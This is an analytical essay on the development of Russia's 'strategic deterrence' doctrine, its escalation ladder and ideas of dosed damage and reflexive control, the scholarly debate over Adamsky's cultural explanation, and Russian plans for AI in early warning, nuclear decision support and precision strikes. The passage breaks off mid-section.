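# Russian "strategic deterrence" doctrine and Russian thinking about military AI

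## Where the Russian idea of strategic deterrence came from, 1991–2016

Strategic deterrence (*strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*) is the Russian state's official concept for restraining its adversaries. It covers nuclear and conventional weapons, diplomacy, economic pressure and information, and it applies both in peacetime and during a war. Western governments mostly use the word deterrence more narrowly, to mean threats, often nuclear ones, that keep a war from starting. Because the Russian concept includes nearly every instrument of the state, it could give AI a role almost anywhere, from missile warning to propaganda. Whether it has done so is harder to establish, because what Russian officers write about strategic deterrence, what Western analysts infer from those writings and what the Russian armed forces possess have often differed widely.

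### The vocabulary

In Western theory, deterrence means persuading someone not to start something, and compellence means making them stop or undo something they have already begun. Threatening to bomb a country's ports if its army crosses a border is deterrence. If the army crosses anyway, bombing a port every day until it goes home is compellence. On this view, deterrence has failed once the fighting starts.

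The Russian terms do not match that distinction. Kofman, Fink and Edmonds (2020) explain them in *Russian Strategy for Escalation Management*, a study for CNA, a US federally funded research centre. Translators usually render *sderzhivanie* as "deterrence", but it literally means holding back. Kofman and colleagues consider "containment" a closer match because the word also covers non-coercive ways of dissuading an adversary. *Ustrashenie*, or fear inducement, means getting an adversary to refrain by making him fear the consequences. *Silovoe sderzhivanie*, or forceful deterrence, means deterring through the limited use of military force, such as a single missile strike. *Prinuzhdenie* means compellence.

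Russian military writers count a wartime strike meant to make the enemy halt as forceful deterrence, although the standard Western term for it is compellence. Fink (2017), in *The Evolving Russian Concept of Strategic Deterrence*, also found that Russian analysts do not address the difference between escalating to gain a military advantage and escalating to make the opponent stop.

Russian planners adopted the word *sderzhivanie* ("deterrence") late. The political scientist Kristin Ven Bruusgaard traces its history in a chapter of *Russian Concept of Deterrence in Contemporary and Classic Perspective*, a 2021 volume edited by Forsström. Soviet writers used the word mainly to describe Western policy. They described their own policy as preventing war. Politicians were to create the conditions for avoiding a war, and the military was to prepare to win one if the politicians failed.

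### Nuclear weapons as a stopgap

The main provisions of Russia's 1993 military doctrine used the term "deterrence" to describe the purpose of Russian nuclear weapons, which no earlier doctrine had done. They also dropped the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

Russia developed the idea of strategic deterrence because its conventional forces were weak. The 1991 Gulf War had shown what American precision weapons could do, and the Russian General Staff modelled their possible effects on Russia. In one scenario, conventional strikes alone destroyed a quarter of the strategic forces in the Far East in three days. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo. According to Ven Bruusgaard's account in Forsström's volume, Moscow concluded that Western precision weapons were improving fast while Russia lagged badly, and that NATO was willing to use them without a mandate from the UN Security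 Council.

In 1999 three military theorists, Levshin, Nedelin and Sosnovsky, published an article on using nuclear weapons to "de-escalate" a war. They argued that a limited strike early on could convince the attacker that continuing was too dangerous. Ven Bruusgaard (2017), in *The Myth of Russia's Lowered Nuclear Threshold*, treats the article as the seminal text of a period in which Russian leaders did contemplate using nuclear weapons sooner. The large Zapad-1999 exercise reportedly included such a strike. The military doctrine that Vladimir Putin signed in April 2000 kept open a nuclear response to large-scale conventional aggression in situations "critical to the national security" of Russia, a phrase that could be read broadly.

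The drafters presented the doctrine as one for a "transitional period". According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia's Military Doctrine* (2000), the phrase referred to Russian politics and international relations generally. Ven Bruusgaard reports that Russian officials and analysts also described the heavy reliance on nuclear weapons as temporary, to last until conventional forces could take over some of their role. Andrei Kokoshin, a former secretary of Russia's Security Council, had questioned this reliance in 1999, writing that nuclear deterrence was not a cure-all and could not make up for economic or political weakness. The arsenal had not prevented the wars in the North Caucasus.

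### Which document made the concept official

A Russian Defence Ministry strategy document became public after an enlarged meeting of the defence leadership, attended by Putin, in October 2003. Poti (2003), in *Egy új orosz biztonsági-katonai stratégia kontúrjai*, found its appearance somewhat unexpected, since Russia had adopted a full set of security documents only three years before. Analysts commonly trace the idea of "dosed" force, meaning force in measured portions, to this document and credit it with an early official use of the term strategic deterrence.

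Even if the phrase "strategic deterrence" was in use by 2003, the broad concept, which joins military and non-military means, seems to have mostly developed later. Forsström shows that Russian writers in these years treated "strategic deterrence" and "nuclear deterrence" as the same thing. Makhmut Gareev, the president of the Academy of Military Sciences, did not use the word "deterrence" when he discussed in 2003 how to prevent and neutralise threats.

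The Russian idea of strategic deterrence dates from about 2005, when articles on its "conceptual foundations" started to appear in the journal *Military Thought*. The theorists were working on the problem of credibility. Few would believe that Russia would start a nuclear war over a border clash or a "colour revolution", a popular uprising like the one in Ukraine in 2004, so Russia needed other ways to respond to threats of that size.

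*Russia's National Security Strategy to 2020*, which President Dmitry Medvedev approved on 12 May 2009, lists strategic deterrence among the goals of national defence. Its paragraph 26 defines the concept as a set of connected political, diplomatic, military, economic, informational and other measures for heading off or reducing the threat of destructive action by an aggressor state or coalition. Ven Bruusgaard's 2021 chapter gives the military doctrine of February 2010 as the concept's first official appearance, but the strategy was approved nine months earlier.

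*О Военной доктрине Российской Федерации* (decree of 5 February 2010) added conventional precision weapons to the doctrine's means of strategic deterrence, providing for their use in strategic deterrence "of a forceful nature". (Fink dates this step to the 2014 doctrine, but Kofman and colleagues locate the phrase in point 22 of the 2010 text.) It also narrowed the condition for answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The attack now had to threaten the very existence of the state. Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of the Security Council, had announced beforehand that the doctrine would provide for nuclear pre-emption, but the published version did not.

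The doctrine was a statement of intent on conventional weapons, because most of them did not exist yet. After Russian forces performed poorly in the 2008 war with Georgia, the government launched a rearmament programme worth 20 trillion roubles, but in 2010 the short-range Iskander was the only new precision missile in service.

The next doctrine, *Военная доктрина Российской Федерации* (2014), which Putin approved on 25 December 2014, introduced "non-nuclear deterrence", meaning foreign-policy, military and military-technical measures that use non-nuclear means to prevent aggression. By then Russia had deployed a new air-launched cruise missile, the Kh-101, which gave it some capability to support this policy.

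The definition that analysts quote most came a year later, in paragraph 36 of the *Russian National Security Strategy, December 2015* (2015). It again combines political, military, diplomatic, economic and informational measures, and adds "military-technical" ones. These measures are meant to prevent attacks on Russia and protect its sovereignty and territorial integrity. According to the same paragraph, Russia achieves this by maintaining a sufficient nuclear deterrent and keeping its forces at the required readiness. Although the definition is broad, it emphasizes military force. Kofman and colleagues found the same emphasis in the military journals.

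In an earlier paragraph of that strategy, the Kremlin accused the United States and its allies of a policy of "containing" Russia through political, economic, military and informational pressure. The Russian noun is again *sderzhivanie*, and the mix of means is much the same as the one the Kremlin prescribed for itself.

### The argument with "hybrid warfare"

Few people in the West were reading these paragraphs in 2014 and 2015. Russia had annexed Crimea and was fighting in eastern Ukraine while denying it, which was popularly called "hybrid warfare". According to Lanoszka's *Russian hybrid warfare and extended deterrence in eastern Europe* (2016), observers meant a subtler use of force that gave the Kremlin plausible deniability and let it avoid some of the burdens of fighting Ukraine's army directly. *The Russian Hybrid Threat Revisited* (2016), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, treated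 hybrid war as Russia's actual strategy. It listed tools ranging from information warfare, illicit finance and deniable cyber operations to gas deliveries and regular troops.

Ven Bruusgaard argued in 2016 that Western analysts were preoccupied with hybrid warfare, when understanding Russian security policy required starting with strategic deterrence, which combines nuclear, non-nuclear and non-military means. Russian theorists had debated strategic deterrence for years, and the state had written it into its doctrine and strategy. Hybrid warfare was not an explicit part of Russian military doctrine, and Russian analysts regarded it as a Western construct. She considered it uncertain whether Moscow intended a Ukraine-style operation against a NATO member, but clear that it was determined to deter NATO from encroaching on Russian security interests.

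The 2009 and 2015 texts are enough to show that she was right about what Russian doctrine contains. Russia's motive is less settled. The ICDS list of tools overlaps heavily with the official Russian definitions, and the disagreement is about what the tools are for. Doctrine is poor evidence of that, because a state that regards its wars as defensive will describe an attack as deterrence. Fink notes that Russian strategic deterrence rests on this view of conflicts as defensive, preventive and just. Akimenko (2021) includes both offensive and defensive tools in the concept and sees it as combining containment, deterrence and coercion, any of which could describe a cyberattack on a neighbour.

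### The argument with "escalate to de-escalate"

The other rival reading is that Russia would use one or a few nuclear weapons early in a conventional war to shock the other side into giving up. This is usually called "escalate to de-escalate", and the US government adopted this reading in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. In one version, Russia is losing and wants to end the war before it gets worse. In another, it has just seized part of the Baltic states and threatens nuclear retaliation if NATO tries to take the land back.

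There is a plausible case for it. The 1999 article proposes something very like this, and an exercise appeared to rehearse it. Russia kept around 2,000 non-strategic nuclear warheads, which are meant for use within a region rather than between continents and suit limited strikes. NATO would have had trouble defending the Baltic states. Russia could also have a classified nuclear policy that goes further than the published one. *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, published more recently by RUSI, a London defence institute, describes how Russia has built up flexible regional nuclear options since the Cold War to offset conventional disadvantages.

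Ven Bruusgaard answers that the evidence is old. The idea dates from a time when Russia had no good conventional options. Russian theorists disputed it even then, and no official doctrine ever contained it. Since 2000 the published conditions for nuclear use have become stricter. She argues that if the Kremlin had wanted to seem irrational enough to use nuclear weapons, the 2014 doctrine was the perfect opportunity, because the West was still in shock over Crimea. The Kremlin chose instead to publish a passage on non-nuclear deterrence. She allows that a secret doctrine may exist, but argues that a secret policy contradicting the public one would only confuse the adversary it is supposed to deter. The Baltic scenario, a Russian land grab, also differs from the large conventional assault on Russia that the theorists of 1999 had in mind.

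The argument from published doctrine is decent but not strong evidence, because governments do publish reassuring documents. The point about setting seems stronger, since it concerns the actual subject of the article the theory came from.

Kofman and colleagues call the slogan simplistic and erroneous, and trace it to debates of the late 1990s and mid-2000s. But their own findings partly support the other camp. They collected over 700 Russian articles, mostly by officers at military research institutes, and found that limited nuclear strikes remain an accepted option in regional and larger wars, after conventional strikes. They also found that "de-escalation" has a more modest meaning in Russian than in English. It can mean keeping the fighting below some level, or pausing it for talks, without anybody having won. An essay on CNA's research in War on the Rocks accordingly found a kernel of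 truth in each camp's view. Both camps accept that Russia might use nuclear weapons first in a war with NATO, but they disagree about how early. This can't be settled from the articles because, as the CNA study acknowledges, nobody outside knows how much of this thinking Russia's political leaders would approve in a crisis.

### What Ven Bruusgaard revised

In 2017 Ven Bruusgaard expected precision missiles to take over some of the tasks of nuclear weapons. Her later work is more guarded. Nearly all the new missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so Russia renewed its regional nuclear arsenal as it built a conventional strike force. The shift away from nuclear capabilities that her thesis would predict did not appear. In the 2021 chapter the two kinds of weapon reinforce each other, because conventional options delay the decision to use nuclear weapons and make the nuclear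 threat behind them more credible.

Evidence from the war in Ukraine is consistent with her underlying claim that conventional weakness drives nuclear reliance. According to BusinessLIVE's *Ukraine war drives shift in Russian nuclear thinking* (2024), a January 2024 report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies found that the war had reduced Russia's confidence in its conventional forces and made non-strategic nuclear weapons more important to it.

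She had also come to doubt that strategic deterrence works as its theorists intend. Russia had warned for years against NATO troops near its borders. She points out in her chapter in Forsström's volume that nobody in NATO was considering stationing any in Poland or the Baltic states at the time. NATO sent troops there after Russia's 2014 operation in Ukraine. The risks of misreading would be greater in wartime. The other side could mistake a limited strike that Moscow meant as a warning for the start of a full campaign. She writes that Russian theorists are "simply hypothesizing" when they predict that an advanced society would give in to such pressure.

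## How threats, measured damage and information are meant to work together

In a 2020 CNA study, Kofman and colleagues pieced together Russian theorists' detailed account of why an adversary should give in to limited strikes. They judged about 150 of the articles they had collected to be directly relevant to escalation management, which means using threats and limited force to keep a conflict from growing or to end it on acceptable terms. These articles set out options that political leaders may reject, and some authors also write to benefit their own branch of the military. Researchers at Strategic Rocket Forces institutes, for instance, keep looking for ways to use strategic rockets earlier in a conflict.

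### From the first warning to nuclear retaliation

The articles generally divide a conflict into three phases. During "demonstration", Russia shows what it could do. During "adequate damage infliction", it inflicts limited but increasing damage. During "retaliation", its strategic nuclear forces carry out large-scale strikes because attempts to manage the conflict have failed.

In 2010 two Russian military analysts, Muntyanu and Pechatnov, arranged the steps within these phases as a "deterrence ladder". Suppose, for example, that Russia has a dispute with a neighbour over a strait and the neighbour's allies start moving bombers into the region.

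The lowest level of deterrence applies to what Russian doctrine calls a military threat, when war has become a real possibility. Russia raises the readiness of its forces, test-fires a new missile and warns that it could hit vital targets with conventional weapons. It also increases political, economic and information pressure.

If the bombers keep arriving and Moscow decides that an attack is close, the crisis enters the "threatened period". Russia then adds nuclear threats to the conventional ones and may fire a single precision missile at, say, a remote radar station. Muntyanu and Pechatnov still count this strike as demonstration, although Russia would be firing first.

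Fighting between the two countries alone is a local war. Russia commits its ordinary forces and fires groups of precision missiles at targets on the neighbour's territory. Once the allies join, the war becomes regional, and Russia uses precision missiles en masse. At this level the ladder also includes a demonstration nuclear explosion and one or several strikes on enemy troops with non-strategic nuclear weapons.

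In a large-scale war, fought between coalitions or the biggest powers, Russia would use non-strategic nuclear weapons en masse against enemy forces. It would also begin single or grouped nuclear strikes on military and economic targets, some of them by its strategic forces. At the highest level, nuclear war, it would use all its weapons.

A real crisis could skip stages. If the allies joined on the first day there would be no local war, and Russia might open the regional war with the measures listed for a local one. Other Russian authors have proposed intermediate steps, such as laying nuclear mines in ports or striking a third country, which they consider safer than hitting the main adversary.

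Russia threatens different targets from the ones it plans to hit. Kofman and Fink (2020), in *Escalation Management and Nuclear Employment in Russian Military Strategy*, explain that threats concern "vitally important" objects, such as nuclear power stations and chemical plants, whose destruction could kill many people. For limited strikes, planners prefer "critically important" objects, such as electrical substations and satellite systems, which matter to the economy or the military but can be disabled with few civilian deaths. During these strikes, the adversary is supposed to worry about losing the vitally important objects.

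### Why each rung needs the next

A missile that knocks out one substation does little harm by itself, but in the Russian theory it frightens the target government, which has to wonder whether a nuclear weapon will follow. Such strikes also make a nuclear threat more credible. Few governments would believe one on the first day of a dispute over a strait, but they might after two weeks of missile strikes.

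The whole approach depends on the strategic nuclear arsenal. A limited nuclear strike is more frightening if it could lead to an all-out exchange, and the same prospect discourages the adversary from answering with nuclear weapons. In 2019 three Russian analysts, Sterlin, Protasov and Kreydin, compared limited nuclear threats to the upper part of a building whose foundation is the ability to retaliate. They wrote that without that ability, such threats would stop deterring and would give both sides reasons to strike first.

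This arrangement has a weakness: if the adversary is confident that Russia's leaders will stop at some rung, the rungs below it lose much of their force. According to Kofman and Fink, Russian officers strongly doubted that their own political leadership would authorise nuclear weapons early in a conflict.

Russian planners turned to strategic conventional weapons, which are non-nuclear weapons, chiefly long-range precision missiles, that they expect to change an adversary's decisions about the war. Whether a weapon is called "strategic" depends more on its role than on its hardware. A brigade armed with Iskander-M missiles normally belongs to the general-purpose forces and supports a ground army with strikes up to 500 km away. Kofman and colleagues explain that when it fires cruise missiles at vital infrastructure 500 to 2,000 km away, it is acting as part of the strategic deterrence forces.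 The warhead in that role can be conventional or nuclear, and those tracking the incoming missile may not know which.

Kokoshin, the former Security Council secretary, proposed that conventional strikes start with military targets such as intelligence and command centres. Later strikes could hit civilian infrastructure, but never nuclear power stations. He wanted these strikes to serve as a final warning before the selective use of relatively low-yield nuclear weapons.

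In 2008 critics at a Russian Defence Ministry institute argued that precision missiles were less cost-effective than nuclear weapons and, in a regional war, less credible than a threat of preventive nuclear use. An analyst at another institute warned in 2014 that even small civilian losses from conventional strikes needed careful thought beforehand. Russian writers also disagreed about who should run non-nuclear deterrence. Some favoured regional commands because they could react more flexibly than the centre in Moscow.

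The ladder does not require Russia to match what the other side uses. Kofman and colleagues found that the Russian articles did not focus on answering a weapon with one of the same size. Kofman and Fink found no theory in the Russian writings that Russia could exploit its low-yield nuclear weapons because the United States had few of its own, although American planners had worried that it would. In their view, the problem for the United States is that it would have less at stake than Russia in a war near Russia's borders, and smaller American warheads would not change that.

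### How much damage is enough

For all-out nuclear retaliation, the standard is "unacceptable damage", which Russian writers in the CNA sample often express in warheads, starting from American figures. The "McNamara criterion", named after the US defence secretary of the 1960s, required 400 strategic warheads to reach their targets. US planners later cut this to 200, the "Brown criterion". In 2015 a group of Russian authors wrote that no more than 100 one-megaton warheads would probably be enough. Other prominent Russian experts have argued that most political leaders, particularly American ones, would find the loss of a single city unacceptable. These estimates vary so widely that the standard is not very exact, even though this part of the theory has the longest history of calculation.

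In ordinary combat, commanders use a more practical measure called "assigned damage", which they set according to what an operation needs. On one Russian scale, a target is defeated when 50–60% of it is destroyed, suppressed at 30–35% and weakened at 10–15%. Staff officers can check figures like these against photographs.

"Deterrent damage" is what Russia would try to inflict on the middle rungs of the ladder, and it is much harder to pin down. A 2010 Russian policy document on nuclear deterrence, quoted in a later article, defined it as damage greater than the benefit the aggressor expects from using force. Analysts at the General Staff's strategic research centre had written in 2008 that its upper limit was unacceptable damage. Together the two statements give an inequality:

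*B* < *D* ≤ *U*

*B* is the benefit the aggressor expects, *D* is deterrent damage and *U* is unacceptable damage. Suppose the neighbour values control of the strait at 10 points, and 100 points of damage would ruin the neighbour. Russia then needs to inflict, or credibly threaten, a little more than 10 points of damage. Russian authors recommend increasing the damage in steps. Russia would strike, wait for the reaction and strike harder if the war continued.

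These values depend on what the adversary's leaders think. A Russian staff can count wrecked substations, but a week-long blackout might count as 3 points of damage to a government with plenty of generators and 30 to one facing an election. *B* can also change. Kofman and colleagues point out that the stakes grow during a war, and that a country's political aims may expand as it suffers. If a strike does 5 points of damage but makes an angry public want 8 points more from the war, the strike leaves Russia further from its goal.

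Coalitions make the estimate even harder. Russian theorists hope that hurting one member will spread doubt among the others, so they need to guess how each government will react to its own losses and to its allies' losses.

Dosing damage is a reasonable response to this uncertainty, because Russia could start low and adjust without knowing the right amount in advance. But this only works if the adversary recognises each strike as limited, and if Moscow has the time and information to judge the reaction before the next strike.

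Russian authors acknowledged the problem. In 2004 Sosnovsky, who co-wrote the 1999 article on "de-escalation", called setting the level of deterrent damage a "highly complicated and as of yet unresolved military-scientific problem". By 2015 there was apparently still no scientific way to assess this damage or decide how large a dose to inflict, and articles from 2016 and 2017 suggest the problem remained unsolved.

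Russian analysts had not agreed on what "deterrent damage" meant. Researchers at the Defence Ministry's 46th institute defined it as strictly dosed damage to the aggressor's vital infrastructure. Another analyst at the institute defined it as the least damage that would leave an enemy too weak to threaten Russia. Weakening an enemy does not necessarily persuade it of anything, so the two definitions could lead to quite different target lists. Other analysts argued in 2015 that Russia could not reliably tell whether its own strategic deterrence forces had suffered unacceptable damage, which raises doubts about whether it could measure damage to an enemy.

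Russian institutes had already written software for planning precision strikes. AI might in principle help with the harder task of predicting how a government would react, but it would have few past attacks of this kind to learn from.

### Shaping what the adversary believes

If deterrent damage depends on how an adversary perceives it, a state can try to shape that perception directly. Russian theorists call this reflexive control, which means feeding the adversary information chosen so that its own reasoning leads it to the decision the state wants.

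Say a general wants the enemy to move its reserves north. He chooses what the enemy will see by sending columns of empty trucks north in daylight, where enemy drones will film them. The enemy's staff sensibly concludes from the footage that an attack is coming there and moves the reserves.

Russian authors describe the same procedure for deterrence. Russia studies what particular decision-makers want and fear, works out what would move them, and passes on information that fits their existing way of thinking. In the crisis over the strait, Russia might learn that one allied prime minister fears a winter blackout. It could then let that country's intelligence service discover a rehearsal for strikes on power grids. If the plan worked, the prime minister would decide to stay out of the war and believe the decision was her own.

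Writers in the CNA sample consider reflexive control most useful when a crisis is about to turn into a war, and better for changing behaviour in the short term than in the long term. In 2011 Pechatnov recommended using it to choose targets according to what the particular adversary would find unbearable. In another 2011 article, a young researcher at the 46th institute proposed targets such as leaders' country houses and business assets, as well as monuments and religious buildings to affect the population. Kofman and colleagues caution that this article may not represent Russian thinking in general.

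Reflexive control faces the same difficulty as deterrent damage, because both require accurate knowledge of how particular people think. Its proponents acknowledge that the same action can have opposite effects on different adversaries. Bombing a cathedral to demoralise a country seems especially likely to strengthen its resolve instead. The case for the method also rests on theoretical articles, which are weaker evidence than examples of governments backing down because of it.

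### Adamsky's cultural explanation

The CNA study mainly describes how the system is supposed to work. In *The Russian Way of Deterrence*, the Israeli scholar Adamsky also tries to explain why Russians came to think this way. He finished most of the book a few months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He traces the Russian approach to the country's strategic culture, national mentality, military customs and intelligence traditions. One such tradition is an emphasis on morale and psychology, which Russian strategists have long used to make up for inferior technology.

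According to Adamsky, the Russian approach relies less on verbal threats than on continuous contact with the adversary through exercises, cyber operations or limited force. Russian experts consider this contact necessary before coercion can work at all. On this view, going to war moves deterrence to a more forceful stage and does not mean that it has failed.

*How Can “Deterrence à la Russe” Explain Israel’s October 7 Failure?*, Rakov's 2024 review of the book, describes information as the glue that holds nuclear and conventional coercion together, because every threat has to reach somebody's mind. The Russian category of information is very broad and includes cyberattacks, electronic warfare, psychological operations, subversion and even diplomacy. These tools let Russia put pressure on an adversary in peacetime with less risk, since they stay below the accepted legal threshold of war.

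Adamsky adds an idea of his own, the "culmination point" of coercion. He adapts it from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who wrote that an attacker eventually reaches a point after which pushing further makes his position worse. In Adamsky's version, more pressure makes the adversary more cautious up to the culmination point but provokes the adversary beyond it. In an example Rakov takes from the book, Adamsky suggests that Putin wanted concessions, not a war, when Russia issued its ultimatum on European security in December 2021. But Moscow had made so many threats over the previous decade that Western governments took this one for a pretext to invade.

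That reading of Putin's intentions is open to doubt, since he invaded two months later. The general point is more convincing, because a government that threatens constantly makes it hard for others to tell which threats are serious.

### What the critics say

Four specialists, including Kofman and Massicot, reviewed the book in *Book Review Roundtable* (Texas National Security Review, 2024). All found it valuable but disagreed about how much culture explains.

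Kofman objects to the terms that Adamsky coins, including "cross-domain coercion", his English equivalent for strategic deterrence, because Russian officers sort their methods by the type of war or the stage of a confrontation, while sorting them by domain, such as cyber or nuclear, is a Western habit. Kofman also warns that invented terms can spread beyond their authors' control, as happened with the "Gerasimov Doctrine", a label that Western commentators attached to the chief of the Russian General Staff. Massicot disagrees more narrowly, over the meaning of *prinuzhdenie*. Adamsky treats it as something close to intimidation, but she thinks it is nearer to compellence in the Western sense. Her example is Russian pilots who fly dangerously close to foreign aircraft to make them leave an area.

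The most serious objection comes from Roberts, a political scientist, who thinks Adamsky describes the Russian approach well but does not show that culture caused it. She cites an earlier cultural explanation that went wrong, Jack Snyder's 1977 suggestion that Soviet strategic culture might explain Moscow's rejection of limited nuclear war. Historians later learned that the Soviet Union could not carry out controlled, limited strikes until the 1980s. Snyder came to regard culture as "an explanation of last resort".

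The objection has merit because here, too, much of what Adamsky describes has a simpler explanation. Russian theory is mostly about punishing an attacker, and little of it covers simply blocking the attack. Researchers at the 46th institute gave the practical reason that Russia could not afford to rely on defence alone. Massicot likewise cites the country's size and limited money.

Kofman partly defends Adamsky. He treats culture as useful context for understanding state behaviour that looks self-defeating, such as Russia's invasion plan in 2022. But he notes that the United States made similar misjudgements before invading Iraq in 2003, which suggests that overconfidence is not especially Russian. Petersen, the fourth reviewer, wanted more cultural explanation, including an account of how twentieth-century traumas shaped Russian strategy.

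Roberts also notes that neither Adamsky nor the Russian experts can say in advance where the culmination point lies, though Adamsky expects Russian experts to develop a theory that reduces the risk of crossing it. Roberts considers this a gamble with nuclear weapons unless Russia deliberately stays well short of that point. Deterrent damage has the same defect, because in both cases the right amount of pressure can be identified only afterwards, by whether it worked.

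Rakov cites other critics who call the cultural framework vague and impossible to falsify. It is hard to test if peacetime pressure and invasion both count as deterrence in progress. As a possible test, Petersen suggests that deterrence in the Russian sense fails when force does not make the target submit.

In his review of *The Russian Way of Deterrence*, Baev (2024) doubts that the practice was ever as refined as the theory. He writes that Russian coercion has become cruder since the invasion, with clumsy sabotage and hacking in place of coordinated moves.

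The roundtable includes no reply from Adamsky. In his introduction, he anticipates some of the criticism by promising to say when a term is his own and acknowledging that Russian practice often falls short of Russian theory, but he does not settle Roberts's question about causes. In a later article, *Quo Vadis, Russian Deterrence?*, Adamsky (2025) kept the cultural approach and turned to what Russia was learning in Ukraine. He found that one of Russia's main priorities was a strategy for coercing an opponent that has no nuclear weapons but is nearly its military equal.

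## What Russian planners wanted AI to do for deterrence, 2017–2023

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in artificial intelligence would be "the ruler of the world". American analysts quoted the line for years, including on the first page of the CNA study *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023). Putin was talking about national power in general and did not say what AI should do for deterrence.

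A national AI strategy followed in October 2019. Sber, a state-owned bank trying to become a technology company, drafted it after Putin ordered the government to produce one. Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, describe it as a planning document for state programmes up to 2030. The strategy also gave Russian law its first definition of AI, as technology that imitates human cognitive functions and, on specific tasks, gets results at least comparable to a person's. It did not include funding details. Sber had estimated that Russia needed 392 billion roubles for AI through 2024, but by December 2020 planned funding for the government's AI project totalled 86.5 billion, with only 24.6 billion of it from the federal budget.

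The 2021 study came out of a year-long CNA project for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Samuel Bendett, a CNA specialist in Russian military robotics, and seven co-authors found that the state ran most of Russia's AI work. The Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's counterpart to the US defence research agency DARPA, built experimental machines such as Marker, a ground robot for testing neural networks. The state conglomerate Rostec made much of the equipment. In April 2021 the Defence Ministry announced that it would set up a department for AI. CNA concluded that Russia might not be a main driver of AI innovation but did prioritize investing in it.

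Most of the systems in the study's catalogue, such as drones, mines and jammers, were for ordinary fighting. Russian reports often said only that a system had "AI components", and the catalogue includes those systems too. Its technical descriptions are now out of date, but it remains a useful record of what Russian officers and officials wanted.

AI seemed suited to four jobs within strategic deterrence: warning of an attack, advising leaders, aiming limited strikes and influencing what an adversary believes. Russians proposed AI for some of these jobs, but in other cases Western analysts made the connection to deterrence.

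### Early warning and assured retaliation

According to *Russian Military Strategy* (Kofman, Fink and colleagues, 2021), Russian planners saw the main threat as a massed air strike on the country's most important military, economic and political sites. In the nuclear version described by Edmonds and colleagues, the United States would first use precision missiles, cyberattacks and space systems against Russia's leaders, nuclear command network and missiles. If only a few Russian missiles survived, American missile defences might stop most of them, keeping the damage to the United States below the "unacceptable" level. Russia would then have lost the threat that supports deterrence at every lower level.

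Russia relies above all on land-based missiles, especially those on road-mobile launchers, and Russian officers worried that better satellites would find these missiles. Partly for this reason, Russia seems prepared to launch on warning, before the incoming weapons land. That leaves very little time to decide whether an attack is real. AI would sort radar tracks faster and tell a real attack from a false one.

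In January 2021 three Russian colonels, Galkin, Polyandra and Stepanov, wrote in the journal *Military Thought* that Russia had to bring AI into its decision-making to protect itself against an American "global strike". A month later the news agency TASS reported that Russia would add AI to its missile-warning radars to help them measure and assess threats, but that no part of the system would "think" on its own. Air defence was already heavily automated. In a June 2019 exercise in Crimea, a control system linked anti-aircraft missiles, aircraft and the Black Sea Fleet against a simulated surprise attack by 70 cruise missiles.

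Edmonds and colleagues go further than the officers, arguing that Russia is working on AI partly because it worries about whether its nuclear forces would survive. They are inferring a motive, but the Russian articles support it well.

Automation in Russian nuclear forces is much older than modern AI. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", which analysts believe Russia still uses. The system is switched on only in a crisis. If its sensors detect a nuclear attack and the political leaders are incapacitated, it can order the remaining forces to launch. Edmonds and colleagues describe it as semi-automatic, because a human crew supposedly still has to check the sensor reports against the authority the crew has received.

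Perimeter may make a mistaken launch less likely, because a president who gets an ambiguous warning has less reason to launch immediately if retaliation will follow even after his death. Easing the pressure to decide quickly was one of the system's original purposes, along with guaranteeing retaliation. But outsiders know only partly how it works, and McDonnell and colleagues still considered its degree of automation an open question in 2023.

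A newer example is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a large nuclear warhead, meant to cross an ocean without a crew and destroy coastal targets in retaliation. Putin presented it in March 2018 among several weapons that he said could get past American missile defences. It was still in development in 2021. Edmonds and colleagues call it autonomous, or at least semi-autonomous, but could not tell whether it used any machine learning, and they point out that plotting a course across open ocean is fairly simple for a robot. The designer of Avangard, a hypersonic glider from the same group of weapons, claimed that the glider calculates its own route before launch and that nobody, including the Russians who fire it, knows the route in advance.

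Poseidon and Perimeter show that Russia would accept a good deal of automation to make retaliation certain. They are weaker evidence that it would let software decide whether to retaliate, because people launch the Poseidon torpedo and a crew apparently supervises Perimeter.

### Advice for leaders

To use the deterrence ladder, Moscow has to recognise when a dispute is turning into a war. The National Defence Management Centre, the Defence Ministry's main command post, collects information on Russian units, the nuclear forces and events abroad. In December 2019 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, described a system that could predict armed conflicts. Officers would enter data from the period before the 1999 Yugoslavia campaign, such as the number of ships, aircraft carriers and cruise missiles in the area. If similar numbers appeared somewhere else, the system would act as an "alarm clock".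 He said it also recommended responses, based on past mistakes.

Edmonds and colleagues found little information on how the system coded earlier wars or learned from mistakes. Under the design Shoigu described, it might raise an alarm over a large naval exercise, because an exercise can involve as many ships and missiles as the preparations for an attack. A false alarm might prompt Moscow to fire a demonstration missile.

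The January 2021 article by the three colonels contains the clearest Russian statement on AI and nuclear decisions. The colonels, who worked for the Defence Ministry or had ties to Bauman Moscow State Technical University, wrote that decisions on using nuclear forces would need support from AI as "an instrument of analyzing the dynamically changing geopolitical and military environment". The appropriate officials would still make the final decision.

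The Russian authors were responding partly to an American debate. In 2019 two American writers argued that the United States needed its own AI-based "dead hand", and the head of the Pentagon's AI centre publicly rejected the idea the following month. The Russian authors discussed the proposal but, as Edmonds and colleagues note, did not mention the rejection.

Russians openly link AI to nuclear decision support. A journal article by three officers does not establish policy, but Putin expressed a similar view in December 2020, when he said that AI systems should be people's "faithful assistants" and would never replace them.

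### Precision strikes and their effects

Limited strikes require Russia to find the right target, hit only that target and judge the result before striking again. The most explicit Russian claim that AI could itself strengthen deterrence is about weapons for such strikes. *Lengthening the bridge* (Massicot 2021) reviews four articles from *Military Thought* about giving Russia more options before nuclear use. In one, from August 2020, the retired colonels Vokin and Makarov proposed "distance cybernetic weapons", a cross between missiles, aircraft and robots.

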